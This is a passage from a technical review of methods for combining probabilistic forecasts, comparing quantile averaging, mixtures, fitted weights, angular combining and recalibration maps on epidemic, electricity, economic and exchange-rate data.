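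The variance condition does not explain four results. For skewed noise, the mixture predicted better because of its shape, not its width. For the US survey, the quantile average predicted better although its variance was probably further from the right value. For electricity prices and COVID-19 deaths, the quality of the component forecasts may matter more than their calibration, since a poor forecast affects the two averages differently. The networks of Schulz and Lerch were all about equally good, which removes one of the mixture's advantages.

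### How the score and the quantile levels affect the result

Scores also differ in how heavily they penalise a forecast for being too narrow or too wide. Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and a normal forecast has the right mean but half or twice the right SD:

| Forecast's SD | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected pinball loss at 2.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
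| 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.564 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.656 | 0.098 |

Halving the SD raises the CRPS by 8%, and doubling it raises the CRPS by 16%. At the 2.5% level, halving the SD raises the loss by 90%, and doubling it raises the loss by 68%. The CRPS therefore penalises a quantile average that is too narrow less than a mixture that is too wide, while the loss at tail quantiles does the opposite. Cooke's calibration test favours the mixture even more, because with 21 questions or fewer it can hardly detect excessive width.

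This helps explain why Cooke counted 28 failures against 2 while the economic surveys show differences of one to three percent. A forecast whose 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes would usually fail a calibration test with 20 questions, but its CRPS is only 8% above the best possible. If the intervals are meant to protect against rare losses, coverage matters more than the small difference in CRPS suggests.

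However, the mixture does not always predict the tails better. Its extreme quantiles depend on the most extreme components, so they can be much too far apart when those components are wrong. Taylor and Meng found that quantile averaging did particularly well in the tails in the economic surveys, as at the top levels of the COVID-19 forecasts. But at the 2.5% level of stock returns, where most methods had underestimated the losses, giving the extreme forecasts more influence helped.

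## Whether to estimate the weights and the spread from past forecasts

Users who have a record of past forecasts and outcomes can improve on a fixed average by giving more weight to the forecasters who have done better, and by narrowing or widening combined intervals that have had the wrong coverage. Both corrections have to be estimated, and estimates from a short record can make the next forecast worse.

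### Fitting weights to a year of hourly demand

*Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* tested constrained regression under unusually good conditions. Thirteen models forecast nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of the next day's hourly electricity demand in eight zones of New England and in the whole region. The researchers trained the models on data for 2013 and 2014, fitted the weights to the 8,760 hours of 2015, and tested the combinations on 2016. They also tried hour-ahead forecasts for ten Irish households, whose demand is far more erratic, with about 17 months of data in all.

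The table compares each method's pinball loss with that of the equally weighted quantile average:

| Method | New England, nine series | Ten households |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | +2.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate weights at each level, non-negative and summing to one | −1.9% | −0.7% |
| The same without the constraints | −0.9% | +0.5% |
| Unconstrained weights on all 117 quantiles | −0.4% | +9.1% |

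In New England, plain averaging accounted for more than half of the improvement over the best single model, and fitting the weights accounted for the rest. The constraints doubled the gain from fitting there. For the households, fitting gave a small gain with the constraints and a small loss without them. The regression used all nine quantiles from every model, so it had 117 weights to fit at each level, and it fitted a lot of noise in the erratic household data.

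The fitted weights were also erratic. For total demand, one neural network had a weight of 0.44 at the 20% level, 0.28 at the 30% level and zero at the 40% level. Several of the models differed in only one setting, such as network size. When forecasts are this similar, very different weights give almost the same loss, so the individual weights mean little even if the combination predicts well.

*Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* presents the averaged quantile as an estimate of the mixture's quantile, since a few quantiles do not determine the full distributions. But the method chooses the weights to minimise the loss of the averaged quantile, so it can work well even when the averaged quantile is far from the mixture's.

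Penalised quantile regression is another way to restrain the weights. It minimises the past pinball loss plus a penalty proportional to the weights' absolute size, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps when there are many candidate forecasts. In one example, 14 economic predictors each supplied two forecasts of the monthly return on US shares above the risk-free rate, one from a parametric volatility model and one from a flexible curve. Over about 50 years, a penalised combination of these 28 forecasts had a lower pinball loss than equal weights at the 5%, 10%, 90% and 95% levels. But at 5% and 95%, a penalised linear regression on the predictors themselves did slightly better than the combination.

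### Quantile regression on point forecasts

A method with a similar name, quantile regression averaging, combines point forecasts instead of quantile forecasts. Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron developed it for electricity prices. If m_1 and m_2 are two point forecasts, the combined quantile is

Q(q) = b_0(q) + b_1(q) m_1 + b_2(q) m_2

The components don't include any measure of their uncertainty, so the regression has to estimate the spread from past errors. This makes the method useful when forecasters publish only point forecasts. But a forecaster who knows that tomorrow is unusually uncertain can't convey that in a point forecast, as they could with quantiles.

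The constraints that help when combining quantile forecasts don't work when estimating quantiles from point forecasts. If the point forecasts are 98 and 104, a weighted average must lie between them, even if the right 90% quantile is 115. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* includes a close equivalent to using point forecasts, a method that replaces each model's nine quantiles with their average before the regression. Adding the constraints raised this method's pinball loss by 29% for New England's total demand.

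### Weights based on past scores

Instead of fitting weights by regression, one can calculate each forecaster's weight directly from past losses. Aastveit and colleagues do this separately at each level for US economic growth. They combine nine quantile regressions, each based on past growth and one indicator, such as financial conditions or building permits. Model k's weight at level q is

w_k(q) = S_k(q) / (S_1(q) + S_2(q) + … + S_9(q))

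where S_k(q) is the sum, over past forecasts, of 1 divided by the model's loss at that level. The weights are positive and sum to one.

Judging by the reported weights, the formula seems to use the losses of single quarters rather than average losses. At the 75% level, one quarter ahead, the final weights were 0.52 for the model with residential investment and 0.02 for the one with industrial production, and the models' average losses would hardly differ by a factor of 29. Summing the inverses of single losses can give a model a large weight because of one lucky forecast. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 in each of ten quarters, while model B has a loss of 1 in nine quarters and 0.01 in the tenth. Model B gets 84% of the weight, although its average loss is 0.90 and A's is 0.50. Weighting by the inverse of the average loss would give B 36%.

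Over 1995–2019, the combination's CRPS was 59% lower than an equally weighted mixture's for forecasts one quarter ahead and 48% lower for forecasts a year ahead. However, the mixture combined linear models while the combination used quantile regressions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. For the 10% quantile a year ahead, the final weights ranged from 0.075 to 0.141, close to the equal weight of 0.111.

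The weights also depended on which official estimate of growth counted as the outcome. When Aastveit and colleagues used the second published estimate, the model with financial conditions had the largest weight, 0.19, in forecasts one quarter ahead at the 10% level. With the latest revised figures, its weight fell to 0.02, and the model with consumer sentiment had a weight of 0.79.

Epidemic forecasters call a combination trained if it depends on the teams' past performance and untrained otherwise. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds for the United States in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Taylor and Meng, who provide figures for deaths, gave each team one weight for all quantile levels. The weight was inversely proportional to the team's average past WIS, so a team whose score was 25% lower than another's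 got a third more weight. They assigned teams with fewer than five past forecasts the average score of the other teams.

For national deaths, training lowered the quantile average's WIS by 7%, from 897 to 834. But on average across all 52 series, the trained quantile average scored 1.0% worse than the untrained mixture, while the trained mixture scored 2.0% better and the untrained median of the teams' quantiles 1.9% better. The median therefore gave nearly all the benefit of the trained mixture without using past forecasts.

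Weights matter more when some components are clearly worse than others. Taylor and Meng, for example, combined a crude method with a good regression to forecast electricity prices. They made each weight proportional to the method's past CRPS raised to a negative power, and fitted the power to the previous 365 days. A power of zero gives equal weights, while a large one gives nearly all the weight to the best method. With trained weights, the quantile average had a CRPS of 1.78, 7% better than with equal weights and also better than the regression alone.

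### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have long known that plain averages often do as well as averages with estimated weights, which is known as the forecast combination puzzle. This is largely because even the best possible weights usually offer only a small gain over equal weights, and estimation error can easily cancel it.

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent, normal errors with SDs of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, but equal weights raise the SD of the combined error by only 1.7%. They raise the pinball loss by about the same percentage if the combined forecasts have the right spread.

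Fitting weights has a cost that depends on the number of coefficients, k, and the number of independent past outcomes, T. If the linear formula is correct and the errors always have the same distribution, quantile regression's expected pinball loss on new outcomes exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

k q(1 − q) / (2 T f)

where f is the density of the errors at level q. The density is low in the tails, so few past outcomes fall near the quantile and the fit is imprecise there. With normal errors, the excess as a share of the lowest possible loss is:

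| Level | 1 coefficient, 100 outcomes | 10 coefficients, 100 outcomes | 10 coefficients, 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 5% or 95% | 2.2% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 1% or 99% | 7% | 70% | 7% |

The example has only one weight to fit, because the other is 1 minus the first. With 100 outcomes, fitting it is worthwhile at the median, where the possible gain is 1.7% and the loss from fitting is 0.8%, but not at the 5% level. Ten components have nine free weights, so the loss from fitting is nine times as large. At the 1% level, the formula is only a rough guide, because 100 outcomes are too few for the approximation to be reliable.

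Weights are especially hard to estimate at extreme levels such as 1%. Of 100 past outcomes, about one should fall below a correct 1% quantile, and there is a 37% chance that none will. If the quantile is so high that 2% of outcomes fall below it, there is still a 40% chance of seeing no more than one. With 100 outcomes, it is therefore hard to distinguish a correct forecast from one with twice the stated risk, let alone determine how to weight several forecasters. The fitted weights would depend almost entirely on a few extreme outcomes. Aastveit and colleagues left out levels below 10% and above 90% for this reason.

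Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one reduces the error from estimating them, as the household data showed. Using one set of weights for all levels also reduces it. A further compromise is to choose a few good forecasters and weight them equally. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, cite a 2023 result by Diebold and others that a simple average of a small, well-chosen group does at least as well as more complex weighting schemes.

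### Averaging along a slanted line

Even with good weights, the combined forecast may have the wrong spread. Taylor and Meng developed angular combining to obtain forecasts between the quantile average, at an angle of 0°, and the mixture, at 90°. On a chart of the cumulative distribution functions, they draw parallel lines that slope downwards at an angle θ from the horizontal:

y = −tan θ (x − c)

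Each value of c gives one line. Because the line falls and the distribution functions rise, it meets each F_i exactly once, at a value x_i. The combined distribution function passes through the weighted average of these points:

F(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …) = w_1 F_1(x_1) + w_2 F_2(x_2) + …

The angle depends on how the chart is drawn, so Taylor and Meng rescale the horizontal axis to a length of 1, the same as the probability axis.

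In the running example, the components have means of 100 and 120 and SDs of 10 and 5. If the horizontal axis runs from 75 to 135 cases, a line at 45° drops by 1 in probability over 60 cases. One such line meets component 1 at 105 cases, where F_1 is 0.691, and component 2 at 119.4 cases, where F_2 is 0.452. The midpoint of these two points gives a probability of 57% to a count of 112.2 or less, compared with 62% for the quantile average and 47% for the mixture.

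The combined forecast has the same mean at every angle, and its variance is always below the mixture's. If the components have the same scale and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, the variance rises steadily with the angle. Taylor and Meng try every whole number of degrees from 0 to 90 and keep the angle with the best past score.

| | National COVID-19 deaths (WIS), equal weights | The same, trained weights | Electricity prices (CRPS), equal weights | The same, trained weights |
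|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 897 | 834 | 1.811 | 1.714 |
| Mixture | 949 | 885 | 1.789 | 1.719 |
| Fitted angle | 903 | 839 | 1.777 | 1.707 |

In the electricity results, which are for three forecasting methods, the fitted angle with equal weights was significantly better than the mixture at 16 of the 24 hours and better than the quantile average at 22. It was never significantly worse than either. But the gain over the mixture was only 0.6%, while training the mixture's weights gained 3.9%.

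With the shorter COVID-19 record, the fitted angle was 0.8% better than the mixture on average across the 52 series. The fixed angle of 67.5° did better still, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would suit the data. The fitted angle stayed near 0° for Florida and near 90° for Texas. In the surveys of economic forecasters, fitting the angle slightly improved on both averages for US growth and inflation, did as well as the mixture for euro-area growth and inflation, and did 0.9% worse than the mixture for euro-area unemployment.

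Angular combining can't correct the spread when both averages are too wide or both are too narrow. In the two-signal example, where each forecaster sees a different part of the outcome, the quantile average is already too wide, and increasing the angle makes the forecast even wider.

### Reshaping the combined distribution

Gneiting and Ranjan's beta-transformed mixture can become narrower or wider without such a limit. If the mixture gives a probability of F(x) to an outcome of x or less, the transformed forecast gives B(F(x)), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. When both parameters are 1, the forecast stays the same. Equal values above 1 usually narrow it and equal values below 1 widen it, while unequal values can also correct a bias.

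With a = b = 2, B(u) is 3u² − 2u³, which turns a probability of 13.5% into 5%. The new 5% quantile is therefore the mixture's old 13.5% quantile. In the running example, the 90% interval shrinks from 87.2–126.5 to 93.9–123.2.

Taylor and Meng applied this transformation to their trained mixture of COVID-19 forecasts. It lowered the national WIS from 885 to 810, the best result of any method they tried. Across all the series, however, the trained mixture went from 2.0% better than the untrained mixture to 1.4% worse. For electricity prices, where each fit used a year of daily data, the transformed mixture did as well as angular combining with trained weights.

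Knüppel and Krüger's centred mixture, which shifts the components to a common mean, needs no fitting. But it removes the forecasters' disagreement even when it reflects real uncertainty, such as rival scenarios.

These methods and angular combining require whole distribution functions, which users must rebuild if forecasters publish only quantiles. The weighting methods for quantile averages all work directly on the reported levels.

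The spread of a quantile average can also be corrected from a few quantiles. If M is the combined median, one can replace each combined quantile Q(q) with

M + s (Q(q) − M)

and choose the stretch factor s that gives the lowest past WIS. A value below 1 narrows all the intervals in proportion, and no positive value can make quantiles cross. In the two-signal example, the right value is 0.87, which corrects the coverage at every level. A single factor can't correct a bias or an interval that is too wide on one side only. Fitting a separate intercept at each level can, but it requires more data.

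### Corrections that change over time

A fixed correction is wrong if forecasts are too narrow in some periods and too wide in others. Wu and Griffin therefore let the correction change after each outcome. They start from a mixture whose weights depend on past performance, and record the level u = F(y) at which each outcome y falls. These levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, cluster in the middle if they are too wide, and cluster near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow.

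As in the beta-transformed mixture, an increasing function B, here called a map, converts the old probabilities into new ones. Wu and Griffin use either the beta function or a more flexible spline. After each outcome, they adjust the map's parameters in the direction that would have improved the latest logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density at the outcome (higher is better here). They run five versions that update at different speeds, including one that never changes, and give more weight to those that have recently worked well.

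This method responds to a problem only after it shows up in the outcomes. An extended version first uses a small neural network to choose a map based on eight features of the current forecast, such as its width and skewness compared with earlier forecasts. The updating method then corrects any remaining error.

Wu and Griffin compared these methods with a static map, refitted periodically to the whole record, in seven simulated settings of about 2,000 periods each. The static map had a better logarithmic score than the updating one in six of them. When the error in the forecasts was constant, updating lowered the score by 0.015 to 0.021 per period because the map kept adjusting to noise. In the seventh setting, the forecasters' disagreement switched between very small and very large. The errors of the two regimes largely cancelled in the full record, so the static map made little correction.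 Updating the beta map there raised the score by 0.091 over the static map, so the density at the outcome was about 10% higher on average. Adding the neural network raised the gain to 0.118.

The mixture needed less correction on real data. Its monthly forecasts for nine exchange rates were already close to calibrated, and no map significantly improved their logarithmic score at the 5% level. The static spline lowered the score by about 0.04 for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. Wu and Griffin prove that the largest possible expected gain equals a measure of how unevenly the levels u are distributed, so correcting a nearly calibrated forecast can improve the expected score very little, and estimation error can still make it worse.

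The mixture of US inflation forecasts was clearly miscalibrated, because it tended to predict too much inflation. All the maps corrected this well enough to pass the tests for evenly spread levels. The static beta map raised the logarithmic score by 0.032 and the updated one raised it by 0.026, while the static spline, which had 13 parameters fitted to at most 150 past outcomes, lowered it by 0.045. None of these changes was statistically significant. The clearest benefit came from the updated beta map, which improved the score of the 95% intervals by 9%. On a shorter test period of 100 quarters, where a standard test no longer rejected the mixture's calibration, both static maps lowered the logarithmic score.

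### How long and how stable a record each method needs

The formula for the increase in expected loss from estimation gives a rough minimum sample size for regression weights. To keep that increase below 1% with normal errors, each free coefficient needs about 80 independent outcomes at the median, 220 at the 5% or 95% level and 700 at the 1% or 99% level. Ten coefficients at the 5% level would need about 2,200 outcomes, or almost nine years of trading days. Constraints on the weights reduce these numbers, but correlation between successive outcomes, such as demand in consecutive hours, increases them.

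| Method | What forecasters must supply | What the user fits | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from average past scores | A few quantiles | Nothing, or one power | Several scored forecasts from each forecaster |
| Regression weights at each level | Quantiles at that level | One weight per forecaster and level | Hundreds of outcomes, thousands in the tails |
| Quantile regression averaging | Point forecasts | The same, plus an intercept | The same |
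| Stretch factor | A few quantiles | One number | Dozens of outcomes |
| Angular combining | Whole distributions | One angle | Dozens of outcomes, preferably hundreds |
| Beta-transformed mixture | Whole distributions | Two numbers | About a hundred outcomes or more |
| Spline map | Whole distributions | 13 numbers or more | Several hundred outcomes |
| Updated maps | Whole distributions | Parameters that change over time | Hundreds of outcomes, with errors that persist long enough to learn |

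The figures for the last five rows are judgements based on the results above, not proven thresholds. Taylor and Meng began fitting angles after only 10 weeks of COVID-19 data and 12 or 13 quarters of survey data, and the early angles for US inflation fluctuated widely.

Missed forecasts shrink the record available for estimating regression weights. If each of ten teams independently submits a forecast in 90% of weeks, all ten submit in only 35% of weeks, so a two-year record contains about 36 complete weeks. Weights based on past scores can use each team's own record, but a team that joined during a calm period will look better than one that also forecast a surge. Comparing each team with the others that forecast in the same weeks reduces this problem.

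Corrections to the spread are less affected by turnover because they use only the record of the combined forecast, but they still assume that its errors keep the same pattern. If several overconfident teams leave or widen their intervals, a stretch factor fitted to the old record will make the new forecast too wide. Updating the factor can eventually correct this, but in Wu and Griffin's simulations of sudden increases in disagreement, the maps that learned only from outcomes gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods, which is more than half a year for a weekly forecast.
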